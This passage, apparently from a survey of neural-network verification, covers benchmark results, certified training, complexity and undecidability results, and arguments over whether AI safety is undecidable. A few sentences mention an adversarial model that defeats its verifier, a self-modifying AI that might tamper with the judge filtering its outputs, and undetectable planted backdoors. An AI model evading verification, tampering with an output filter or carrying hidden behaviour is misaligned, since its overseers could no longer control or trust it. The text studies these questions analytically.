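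An earlier, stronger definition required high confidence on only one of the two inputs, but the researchers' experiments indicate that even networks that look secure can violate it. The newer version permits a small change that turns a confident correct answer into an unconfident wrong one, so it is useful only where someone treats unconfident answers with caution, for instance by passing them to a person.

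Their tool, TwoSafe, propagates bounds for two runs side by side, plus a third set of bounds for the difference between them. The two-unit network shows why the third set helps. With both input coordinates between −1 and 1, the output of each run lies between 0 and 2. Those two ranges alone allow the outputs to differ by as much as 2, however close the inputs are. If the inputs differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate, propagating bounds on the difference through the layers shows that the outputs differ by at most 0.4.

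Athavale and colleagues put the previous limit for this kind of property at 15 ReLU units. TwoSafe handles networks 500 units wide or with six layers of 50, and up to 561 inputs. That is a large advance in one step, but these networks are still tiny compared with those in work on local robustness. Two of the four case studies are networks in actual use, one that classifies particles at CERN and one that recognises human activities from wearable sensors. Athavale and colleagues also checked the core of their soundness argument in Isabelle, a proof assistant.

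### Controllers and their future behaviour

When a neural network controls a system, each output affects the network's next input. A simulation tests the system from one starting state for a limited time, but a Lyapunov function can establish how it behaves from every state in a region for all future time. The function assigns each state a number $V$, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If $V$ decreases at every step from every state with $V < c$ other than the target, then a system that starts in this region stays there and converges on the target. The verifier therefore has to check only one step from every state in the region.

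A competition benchmark applies this idea to a neural controller for a drone that moves in two dimensions. The network has 275 parameters and six inputs, and each task covers a ring of states with $V$ between two given values. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved 68 of the 80 tasks and refuted the other 12, while no other tool proved any. The designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. The proofs therefore apply to the imitation, and extending them to a real drone would require a separate bound on the imitation's error.

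Safety certificates use a similar argument. A network marks some states as safe, and the verifier must prove that every marked state satisfies the safety constraints and always leads to another marked state. By induction, a system that starts in a marked state never violates the constraints. The competition's cersyve benchmark covers both conditions over the entire bounded state space, for networks with two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Three tools settled all 12 tasks, proving six and refuting six. The benchmark includes a pre-trained certificate and a fine-tuned one for each control task, which probably explains the even split.

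Without a certificate, a verifier has to follow the system through time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four tools worked on 12 such problems. In one, a car with a neural cruise controller must keep a safe gap for five seconds after the car ahead suddenly brakes. The controller has five layers of 20 neurons and acts every tenth of a second, so a proof has to track a set of possible states through 50 runs of the network and the cars' motion between runs. This is in effect a 250-layer network, and overestimates accumulate as they would in one.

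The starting conditions are correspondingly narrow. The lead car starts between 90 and 110 metres along the road and the following car between 10 and 11, and each car's speed varies by 0.2 metres per second. Another problem is to determine whether a simulated vehicle reaches a target within ten seconds. The vehicle's controller has 500 neurons in one hidden layer, and the starting position varies by 0.05 in each direction. These specifications cover continuous ranges of states, but the ranges are so small that the specifications are closer to local properties than to properties of a whole operating domain.

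CORA's developers, too, simulate random runs before attempting a proof. If a run violates the specification, they repeat it with guaranteed bounds, because ordinary simulation contains numerical error. Another tool, immrax, models the controllers as acting continuously rather than at fixed intervals, so its results apply to slightly different systems. Sasaki and colleagues consider the behaviour of networks inside physical systems a key open challenge.

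### Properties built into the architecture

Developers can also choose an architecture that guarantees a property for any weights that training produces. If all of a ReLU network's weights, excluding biases, are zero or positive, raising an input can never lower the output. This property, called monotonicity, has a one-sentence proof that holds for a network of any size.

Ruling out negative weights restricts a ReLU network to convex functions, whose slope never falls as an input grows. Such a network could not learn house prices that level off as floor area increases, even though those prices are monotone.

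Lattice networks avoid that restriction. They combine linear functions $\ell_i$ by taking minimums and then a maximum:

$$f(x) = \max_{j}\; \min_{i \in S_j} \ell_i(x).$$

If every $\ell_i$ increases with an input, so does $f$, and $f$ does not have to be convex. The form also makes some verification problems easy. The output reaches a threshold $c$ at some point in a region only if, for at least one $j$, all the functions in $S_j$ reach $c$ at that point. To prove that the output stays below $c$, a verifier can therefore solve one system of linear inequalities for each $j$ instead of checking exponentially many cases. In the 2026 competition, even general-purpose verifiers settled all 32 tasks on lattice networks. These networks had up to 67 million parameters, but most were zero, and having only two inputs also made the tasks easier.

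A network is 1-Lipschitz if its outputs never differ by more than its inputs do. Developers can ensure this by scaling each weight matrix so that no layer enlarges distances. If the top score for an input leads the next by $m$, no change to that input smaller than $m/2$ can alter the label, so a single forward pass is enough to certify robustness at that input. However, such a network can't react sharply where it should, for example when two very similar images belong to different classes.

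Symmetry is the easiest property to build in. To make a classifier give an image and its mirror image the same scores, run any network $f$ on both and average the results:

$$g(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(x) + f(\text{mirror}(x))\big).$$

Swapping the two images only swaps the two terms, so $g$ is exactly symmetric even if $f$ has billions of parameters that nobody understands. The guarantee requires a second forward pass. It does not ensure that the scores are right, since a symmetric classifier can be wrong about both images.

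### What easier proofs cost in accuracy

Certified training, which makes a verifier's bounds part of the training objective, is less rigid than a special architecture. Ladner and colleagues list results for six image classifiers trained this way to a state-of-the-art level. Standard accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly. Certified accuracy counts only the correctly labeled images for which α,β-CROWN proved, within 1,000 seconds per image, that no allowed change alters the label.

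On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy falls sharply as the permitted change grows. With changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, a seven-layer network reached a standard accuracy of 83.5 percent and a certified accuracy of 66.0 percent. With changes of up to 8/255, even a wider version reached only 57.7 and 34.6 percent. A developer who wants proofs at 8/255 therefore has to accept a classifier that misclassifies about two in five unaltered photographs, whereas a network trained in the ordinary way gets well over 90 percent right.

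Certified accuracy also depends on how long the verifier is allowed to run. At 2/255, the wider network had a higher standard accuracy (85.4 percent) than the narrower one but a lower certified accuracy (60.3 percent). However, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14.3 percent of images for the wider network, compared with 6.6 percent for the narrower one. If all the unfinished proofs had succeeded, certified accuracy would have been 74.6 percent for the wider network and 72.6 percent for the narrower one, so we can't tell from these figures which is more robust.

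Across all six classifiers, 2,994 of 60,000 attempts timed out. The benchmark's designer, Konstantin Kaulen, argues that complete verification is becoming a bottleneck for certified training, because better training has limited value if nobody can establish the guarantees in practice.

### How far verifiers reach

Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won the regular track of the 2025 competition with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. The 2026 regular track was larger, with 24 benchmarks and 3,373 tasks. α,β-CROWN proved 59 percent of them, refuted 35 percent and gave no correct answer for the other 6 percent, nearly always because it timed out or returned "unknown".

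These shares do not predict how a verifier would do on other networks, because benchmark designers choose the tasks and often remove the easy ones or shrink the regions until attacks fail. One benchmark of sentence classifiers, safeNLP, supplied more than half of the counterexamples. Without it, the refuted share drops to 23 percent.

The table shows ten of the benchmarks, in order of their largest network. The last three columns give α,β-CROWN's results in 2026.

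| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller (Lyapunov) | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Safety certificates (cersyve) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
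| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Computer systems (NN4Sys) | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to whether α,β-CROWN can settle a task. It failed on 77 of 200 tasks for vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters, but settled every task for lattice networks up to a thousand times larger. The number of inputs is a better guide. Across the whole track, 206 of the 209 tasks that α,β-CROWN did not settle correctly came from image benchmarks with at least 784 inputs.

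Testing is also easier when a network has very few inputs, so a proof often confirms what a thorough search would have suggested. SobolBox, an entrant that runs the network on well-spread points and then searches for extreme outputs, does not produce proofs. It gave the right verdict on all 32 lattice tasks, which have two inputs, and on all 60 tasks for an aircraft-taxiing controller with four inputs. On an image generator with five inputs, it gave two wrong answers.

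The difficulty of a proof depends on how much the region allows to change inside the network, and the number of inputs is only a rough measure of that. VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, has by far the most inputs, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its tasks. Those tasks range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 inputs, so in some of them very little can vary. In a benchmark with indoor photographs, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 tasks on networks of up to 7.4 million parameters, but the tasks involved tiny camera movements, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre.

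Parameter count still affects how much computation each attempt takes. The organisers' time allowance works out at 20 minutes per task for VGG16 and 100 seconds for the CIFAR-100 classifiers. Only four of the 13 tools proved anything about VGG16.

Networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify, depending on their weights. ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it gives the same output for every input but has more undecided ReLUs. On a benchmark of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 tasks, while Bright, another branch-and-bound verifier, settled 82 and NNV settled 57. Rewriting doesn't change the inputs or whether the property holds, so any added difficulty comes from how the weights represent the function. Certified training instead finds weights that leave fewer ReLUs undecided.

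Architecture also matters. The vision transformers and the CIFAR-100 classifiers both take 3,072 inputs, but a larger share of the transformers' tasks remained open, even though the transformers are much smaller. The designers had already simplified them to two or three layers and replaced an operation that verifiers handle poorly. Each task allowed a change of only 1/255 per pixel, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. A benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, whose units output only −1 or 1, produced no proofs. α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of its 45 tasks and left nine open.

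The data therefore support the view that the region, the kind of property and the training matter more than size, but less strongly than the table suggests, because nobody designed these benchmarks to test it. The largest networks have few inputs or are paired with small regions, and no benchmark includes a property of a large image classifier over every possible image. Athavale and colleagues' results suggest how much the kind of property matters. For networks with 561 inputs, they could prove a relation between all pairs of neighbouring input points, but only when the networks had a few hundred units.

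### What the proofs about language models cover

The safeNLP benchmark comes from work on chatbots that must admit to being machines or must not give harmful medical advice. The verified part is a small classifier with 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 units. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The designers generated variations of a sentence, with typing errors, changed words and paraphrases, and found the smallest box that contained all their embeddings. A proof means the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in that box.

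The proof covers every variation that the designers generated, but not a paraphrase whose embedding falls outside the box. It also doesn't cover the language model that produces the embeddings. The verifiers found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 tasks, but a counterexample is a point inside the box and may not correspond to any sentence. The designers suggest using such verified classifiers as filters in front of larger systems.

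In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied language models, including GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. Their main results concern attention heads, components that give each word in a text a score and turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. These weights determine how much each word draws on every other word. The researchers asked whether the word with the largest weight stays the same when all the embeddings of a prompt change slightly.

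Since a higher score always means a larger weight, it is enough to compare scores. In the simplest case, the lead of a rival word $j$ over the current favourite is a quadratic function of the changes $\alpha_k$, each scaled to lie between −1 and 1:

$$\Delta_j(\alpha) = c + \sum_k a_k \alpha_k + \sum_{k,l} H_{kl}\,\alpha_k \alpha_l.$$

For a symmetric $H$, its value can never exceed

$$c + \sum_k |a_k| + \sum_k \max(0, H_{kk}) + 2\sum_{k<l} |H_{kl}|.$$

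If this bound is negative for every other token, the top-scoring token stays the same throughout the region. GPT-2 normalises its embeddings before it computes scores, so the calculation needs another error term, which also has a proven bound.

They applied the method to two heads in GPT-2's first layer that earlier research had labelled as detectors of repeated words. On 60 prompts with a repeated name, and with changes of up to 0.0005, one head's top choice stayed the same on every prompt, while the other's stayed the same on only one. The proofs therefore showed a difference between two heads that inspection of single runs had put in the same category. At changes of 0.002, all four heads that the researchers compared failed the check.

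These regions cover changes of only 0.001 to 0.002, which is 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest single-word substitution. No region of that size contains a second sentence, so the results don't show how different wording would affect the model's output.

For deeper layers and for the model's final output, the guarantee is also weaker. The method approximates several layers by a linear function and needs a bound on the error. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for a strict bound, but on a small test model it was at least 75 times the error they estimated from samples. In practice they use the sampled error, multiplied by 1.5 or 2 for safety. They found no counterexample in 450 checks, but a sampled error with a safety factor does not give a worst-case proof, or even a stated level of confidence. On GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41 percent of cases,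 while an attack-based search suggested that up to 91 percent might hold. Each example took about 45 minutes.

Other groups, including NeuralSAT's developers, are also working on transformers. But neither safeNLP nor the GPT-2 results establish a global property of a language model. Even the strictly proven statements about GPT-2 concern its internal attention, not the text it writes.

### Averages and behaviour

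Input-output rules and relational properties have both been proved for networks with tens of millions of parameters, as long as the inputs are few or the region is small. No comparable proof exists for an average over a realistic distribution of inputs. The competition's format doesn't allow for one, because each specification defines what counts as a counterexample, and no single input can refute an average. The box-cutting method of Li, Chen and colleagues gives strict bounds on probabilities, but it is practical only with few inputs. Certified accuracy is a proven average, but only over a fixed list of test images.

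No behavioural property, such as honesty, has been proved for a network of any size. Without a formal statement of the property to prove, a larger computer or a better verifier would not change that.

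## Why is verification hard in principle?

The best verifiers still run out of time on many image networks. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, gives a strong reason to think that no algorithm is fast on every ReLU network. The argument relies on translating a well-known hard problem into a network.

Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether variables can each be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is true, where a clause is a condition such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$". With 100 variables there are $2^{100}$ possible settings, but a computer can check any one of them quickly. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP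 and that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every other problem in NP. This is true even with three variables per clause. Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question, and most researchers expect that it doesn't.

### A logic puzzle written as a network

Write true as 1 and false as 0. The clause above becomes

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - x_1 - (1 - x_2) - x_3\big).$$

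Each term $x_1$, $1 - x_2$ and $x_3$ is 1 if its part of the clause is true and 0 if not. If at least one part is true, the ReLU's input is zero or less and the whole expression equals 1. If all three are false, which happens only at $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$, $x_3 = 0$, the ReLU returns 1 and the expression equals 0. Adding one such expression per clause gives a network that counts satisfied clauses.

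A verifier works with ranges, however, so the inputs can also lie between 0 and 1. If every input is 1/2, the three terms add up to 1.5, and the network counts every clause as satisfied whatever the formula says. To exclude such half-true inputs, the network gets a second output, which adds up

$$x_i - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)$$

over all the variables. This expression equals $x_i$ up to 1/2 and $1 - x_i$ from there on, so on $[0, 1]$ it is zero only at 0 and 1. The specification is that whenever the second output is zero, the first is smaller than the number of clauses. A counterexample is then exactly a solution of the formula, and if the formula has no solution, the property holds. Writing down the network takes little longer than writing down the formula, so a verifier that was fast on all such networks would also be a fast algorithm for satisfiability.

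The 2025 verification competition included a benchmark, SAT ReLU, that uses this construction. According to Kaulen and colleagues, Manino generated 50 random formulas that have a solution and 50 that don't, with 2 to 100 variables and one to five clauses per variable. Each formula became a network whose single hidden layer has one unit per clause and two per variable, so no network has more than 700 hidden units. Manino designed the benchmark to catch bugs. The right answer is known for every formula, so any false proof will be noticed.

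### How hard are the exact and approximate versions?

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that verification is NP-hard even for networks with just one layer and simple specifications. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) adds that finding a violation stays within NP for every piecewise linear activation function. In a ReLU network, the on/off state of every ReLU is better evidence of a violation than the counterexample itself, which may contain real numbers with endlessly many digits. Fixing these states leaves a linear problem, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

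Finding a violation is NP-complete, and Bollig derives that proving a property holds is coNP-complete, where coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have quickly checkable evidence. A false property therefore always has a short refutation. But unless NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt, some true properties of ReLU networks have no proof of polynomial length in any format that a computer can check efficiently. The enormous certificates that branch and bound can produce are therefore partly due to the difficulty of the problem itself.

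Settling for an approximate answer doesn't help in the worst case, and one more ReLU is enough to show it. Let $S(x)$ be the first output of the satisfiability network, $B(x)$ the second, and $m$ the number of clauses, and define

$$G(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(S(x) - m\,B(x) - m + \tfrac{1}{2}\big).$$

Moving an input to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers $G$, because the clause count drops by at most $m$ times the distance moved and the penalty $m\,B(x)$ shrinks by exactly that amount. The maximum of $G$ therefore occurs at a true/false setting. If the formula has a solution, the maximum is 1/2. Otherwise, at most $m - 1$ clauses are satisfied at any such setting, so $G$ is zero everywhere. An algorithm that estimated the maximum to within a factor of two, or even a thousand, would distinguish these cases and so solve satisfiability. Unless P equals NP, every fast method of bounding a network's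 output, including linear relaxation, must therefore be very loose on some networks.

$G$ also shows that it is hard to compute a Lipschitz constant, the limit on how fast the output can change. If the formula has no solution, $G$ is constant on the box of allowed inputs, so its Lipschitz constant there is zero. If there is a solution, $G$ must rise from 0 to 1/2 somewhere in the box, so the constant is positive. Estimating the constant to within any fixed factor would distinguish these two cases, so it is NP-hard.

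Counting violations seems to be harder still. On true/false inputs, $G$ is 1/2 at each solution and 0 everywhere else, so with $v$ variables its average over all $2^v$ inputs is the number of solutions divided by $2^{v+1}$. Computing that average exactly would therefore give the number of solutions. Counting solutions is complete for #P ("sharp P"), the class of counting problems that correspond to NP. It is #P-complete even with two variables per clause, where finding a single solution is easy. Sampling can estimate the average roughly, but it can't distinguish an average of zero from a tiny one.

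Bollig also describes cases outside these results. Without any ReLUs, a network is a single linear function, and checking it takes polynomial time. Some specifications are more complicated than "no bad input exists". For example, the requirement that every possible output occur for some input alternates between "for every" and "there is". The coNP result does not cover such specifications, but verifying ReLU networks against them is still decidable, meaning that some algorithm always gives the right answer.

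Verification may not even be decidable for networks with smooth activation functions. Bollig considers networks that mix ReLU, a logarithmic version of ReLU, and the S-shaped functions sigmoid and tanh. An algorithm can decide every specification for these networks if and only if an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski asked whether the latter is possible, and Bollig lists the question as open.

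### Inputs of any length

All of these networks take a fixed number of inputs. Recurrent networks and transformers take sequences as input, and if those sequences can be any length, some questions about the networks are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case, however long it runs.

No algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network with exact arithmetic, whether it accepts any input at all. A recurrent network reads one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. With exact arithmetic, one of these numbers can store a text of any length, since replacing $p$ by $(p + u)/2$ writes the bit $u$ at the front of $p$'s binary digits. Bollig's proof uses a network that builds two strings this way and outputs exactly 1/2 only if they match. Deciding whether such networks accept any input at all would solve Post's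 correspondence problem, a string-matching puzzle that no algorithm solves in general.

Transformers are the architecture behind current language models. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) analyses encoders, which are transformers that read a whole text and return one answer. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified model in which each attention head picks out a single position in the text. The table combines the results of both papers with Bollig's. The question in every row is whether the network accepts at least one input.

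| Network | Inputs and arithmetic | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, no ReLUs | fixed size, exact | polynomial time |
| Feedforward, ReLU | fixed size, exact | NP-complete |
| Recurrent, ReLU | any length, exact | undecidable |
| Recurrent, on/off hidden units | any length | decidable |
| Transformer encoder | any length, precision unlimited or growing with the logarithm of the length | undecidable |
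| Transformer encoder | at most $n$ symbols, $n$ written in tally marks | NP-complete |
| Transformer encoder | at most $n$ symbols, $n$ written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Transformer encoder | any length, fixed number of bits per value | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Transformer with single-position attention | any length, fixed number of bits per value | EXPSPACE-complete |

NEXPTIME resembles NP, except that checking the evidence may take exponential time. EXPSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with exponential memory. The last two rows differ because the papers define attention differently. Both lower bounds unconditionally rule out a polynomial-time algorithm, even if P equals NP. Sälzer and colleagues note that their lower bounds also apply to the encoder-decoder transformers used for translation, which include encoders as a special case.

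How $n$ is written matters because complexity theory measures running time relative to the length of the question. A limit of a billion symbols takes only a few digits to write, so a short question can cover very long texts. For a deployed model with a modest input limit, the tally-mark row applies, and the problem is about as hard as for an ordinary ReLU network.

Bergsträßer and colleagues trace the difficulty to how much a small transformer can express. A transformer whose size grows only polynomially with $N$ can count to $2^{2^N}$, and the shortest text it accepts can be roughly that long. For $N = 10$, that number has 309 digits. Neither tests nor users will ever produce an input of that length, so limiting input length removes this particular danger along with much of the complexity.

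### Does Rice's theorem make AI safety undecidable?

Some researchers go further and argue that the safety of advanced AI is undecidable. They rely mainly on Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

No algorithm can always tell whether a program ever produces a forbidden output. Suppose one could. Take any program $M$ with an input $i$, and write a new program that runs $M$ on $i$, discards anything $M$ prints, and prints the forbidden output if $M$ stops. The new program produces the forbidden output exactly when $M$ stops, so the algorithm could tell whether any program stops on a given input. This is the halting problem, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it.

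Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, conclude from such arguments that no algorithm can decide in general whether an AI system would harm people or whether anyone could contain it. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* combines Turing's result with Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable ways. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, illustrate the theorem with an adversarial model that runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts.

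These arguments establish less about actual systems than they seem to. Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that handles every program, but it still allows proofs that particular programs are safe. It also depends on programs with unlimited memory or running time, and a fixed network with bounded inputs has neither. GPT-2, for instance, reads at most 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,257, so there are about $10^{4814}$ prompts of full length. Running it on all of them would take far too long to be practical, but the process would end, so any precisely stated property of GPT-2's response to a single prompt is decidable.

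Melo and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that checking any finite computer takes a much larger one, which would also need checking, and so on. That isn't quite right for a single network, because a program can check it by trying the inputs one at a time and storing only the current one. This takes barely more memory than the network itself, although it takes exponentially more time. The argument from an adversarial model is also weaker, because that model has to run the verifier within its own time limit. A feedforward network performs a fixed amount of computation per input and can't run a verifier that takes longer than that. In the finite setting, the argument shows only that a verifier can't always be faster than the programs it checks. The theorem is more relevant to an AI agent that writes and runs its own programs for long periods with a lot of storage, because unlimited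 time and memory are a reasonable idealisation of that case.

Melo and colleagues suggest that safety is still achievable if systems are built only from parts that always halt, combined in ways that preserve the desired property. Feedforward networks already halt, and so do recurrent networks that run for a fixed number of steps. Halting makes verification decidable but not practical, because a network that reads $L$ bits has $2^L$ possible inputs. Melo and colleagues propose enumerating the network's linear regions instead, which can take far less work. By the satisfiability construction, though, no such shortcut is fast on every network unless P equals NP.

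Melo and colleagues' more practical proposal avoids verifying the network. A judge, a program that always halts, accepts or rejects each output before it leaves the system. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a default output that the judge is known to accept. The judge therefore accepts every output the combined system returns, whatever the network computes. This requires extra computation, and some of the default outputs will be useless. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the judge. That is easy for a rule such as "the output must lie between 0 and 1", but not for a property such as honesty.

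In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that it is not enough for a system's parts to always halt. He or she grants that any single finite system is decidable, though possibly only with an enormous amount of computation, but argues that a guarantee for a self-improving AI would have to cover every finite system it might turn into. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether a logical statement holds in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita also uses Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether its next self-modification will preserve a safety property.

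The mathematics here is plausible, but it doesn't support Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that lasting certification is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. Suppose a system rewrites itself forever but can't alter the judge that filters its outputs. Each version may compute something different, yet all of them satisfy the judge, and one short proof covers them all. Gumbau Mezquita fairly describes containment methods of this kind as sacrificing generality, speed or exactness, but many developers would gladly make that sacrifice. The harder problem is making sure the system really can't tamper with the judge.

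The same paper argues that no verifier for such an AI can be sound, complete and fast all at once. For ReLU networks, this follows from the satisfiability construction if P ≠ NP, without any assumption about general intelligence.

### A network that computes a hash function

NP-hardness describes only the worst case, so an NP-hard problem can still be easy on almost every instance that anyone encounters. Cryptography needs problems that are hard on typical instances, because a code that is only occasionally hard to break is useless. Its building blocks can therefore be used to construct networks on which verification is hard in this stronger sense.

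A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 scrambles a message into a string of 256 bits. Computing the hash is quick, but nobody has published a way to find a message with a given hash that is substantially faster than guessing, which would take around $2^{256}$ attempts. A ReLU network can compute the same function, because it can imitate the gates of a digital circuit. For bits $a$ and $b$,

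$$\text{not } a = 1 - a, \qquad a \text{ and } b = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1), \qquad a \text{ xor } b = a + b - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1),$$

where "xor" means that exactly one of the two is true. Any circuit for messages of a fixed length can be built from these gates, so the network needs only about as many units as the circuit has gates.

Suppose a neural network computes SHA-256. Someone picks a random message, computes its hash $h$, and publishes the network with the claim that no input produces $h$. The publisher knows this is false, because the original message produces $h$. Everyone else can read all the weights and run the network as often as they like, but to refute the claim they have to invert SHA-256. A complete verifier that was fast on this network would break the hash function. So someone can know every weight of a network and still be unable, in practice, to answer a simple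 question about what it can output. Theorists have also proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant behaviour in it that no efficient inspection will detect.

### Worst cases and trained networks

People don't normally train networks to solve logic puzzles or compute hashes, and an NP-hard problem can still be easy in many cases. Satisfiability is NP-hard, but chip designers routinely use programs that solve formulas with millions of variables. Random formulas with three variables per clause also tend to be easy, except near about 4.3 clauses per variable, where they switch from almost always having a solution to almost never having one.

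Verification also has easy special cases. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* raises the question of whether limiting the number of inputs or layers makes the problem efficiently solvable. A counting argument shows that it does for one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs. With two inputs, each ReLU switches on or off along a straight line in the plane, so 128 ReLUs divide the plane into at most 8,257 regions. A verifier can check those one by one instead of considering all $2^{128}$ conceivable on/off combinations. This helps explain why networks with few inputs did so well in the competition.

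Depth weakens the argument because each layer can fold the previous layer's output. The function $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{1}{2})$ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Applying it $k$ times gives $2^k$ straight pieces with only one input and two units per layer. But training won't necessarily produce that many pieces.

The theorems above do not determine whether ordinary training tends to produce networks that are easy or hard to verify. Developers can use certified training to make a network easier to verify, though this reduces its accuracy somewhat. Ordinary training also seems unlikely to produce something like a hash function by accident, because it proceeds by small improvements and a half-finished hash function is no better than none. However, verifiers time out on some trained image networks, and it is unclear whether these networks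 are inherently hard to verify or only hard for current methods.

Whether P equals NP was still unknown in late November 2026. If the two classes are equal, every ReLU network can be verified in polynomial time, though the algorithm might be too slow to use. A proof that they differ would mean that no polynomial-time algorithm can verify all ReLU networks, but we still wouldn't know whether any particular trained network is hard to verify.

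## What do weak emergence and computational irreducibility claim?

NP-hardness and undecidability concern whole classes of problems, but some philosophers and scientists make a related claim about individual systems. They argue that even when a system's rules are simple and fully known, the only way to find out what it will do can be to run them step by step. The philosopher Mark Bedau calls large-scale behaviour of this kind weakly emergent. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no way to find its outcome with substantially less computation than running it.

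### What only simulation can derive

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) considers a system $S$ made of many small parts. The parts have microstates, and the whole has macrostates, which are large-scale states that consist entirely of microstates. A rule $D$, the microdynamic, determines how the parts change over time. A macrostate of $S$ is weakly emergent if and only if it "can be derived from D and S's external conditions but only by simulation". The external conditions are the starting state, anything that later enters the system, and the outcomes of any chance events. Simulating the system means applying $D$ repeatedly under these conditions and checking whether the macrostate appears.

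Unlike a strongly emergent state, a weakly emergent one can be derived from the rules for the parts. In the philosopher Timothy O'Connor's account of strong emergence, which Bedau criticises, a property of the whole acts directly on the parts, with a power that doesn't come from them. If such a property existed, a simulation that applied only the rules for the parts would get their behaviour wrong. A weakly emergent state never has this effect, because the whole influences a part only through the other parts. Bedau accepts that strong emergence is logically possible but finds it "uncomfortably like magic" and irrelevant to science. He notes that its defenders kept citing the same few papers, which were then about 25 years old.

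Bedau's simplest examples come from the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. Each cell on a grid is either alive or dead, and all cells update at once. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive. A living cell survives if two or three neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies.

A little reasoning is enough to predict what some patterns will do. In the "block", a square of four living cells, each cell has three living neighbours, so it survives. No dead cell nearby has more than two living neighbours, so none comes alive, and the block never changes. The "glider" has five living cells and reappears after four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. If nothing gets in its way, it repeats this move every four steps, so after four million steps it will have moved exactly a million cells.

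The R-pentomino also starts with five living cells, but nobody knows a comparable argument for it. It grows irregularly and throws off gliders. After 100 steps it includes five blocks and one glider, and after 150 steps three blocks and two gliders. To find out whether it grows forever, one has to run it. It stops growing after 1,103 steps, leaving stable remains that fit into a region of 51 by 109 cells, not counting the escaped gliders. Bedau therefore counts the limit on its growth as weakly emergent.

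For both the glider and the R-pentomino, someone runs the pattern until its behaviour becomes regular and then reasons that it will stay regular. The run takes four steps for the glider and 1,103 for the R-pentomino, so for single patterns the difference between calculating and simulating looks like a matter of degree. Bedau mentions that his definition of weak emergence could be made more or less strict.

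Bedau also asks whether a pattern soon produces a glider, for instance one that appears within 100 steps and lasts at least 12. A block clearly doesn't, and a lone glider clearly does. For most patterns, Bedau thinks the only way to find out is to run them. He shows two random patterns, one of which had produced a glider by step 26, while the other had produced none by step 115. We can still run many random patterns and measure the share that quickly produce gliders, and most do. This tendency is a statistical law about weakly emergent states, and Bedau says that observation is generally the only way to discover such laws.

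### Would unlimited intelligence help?

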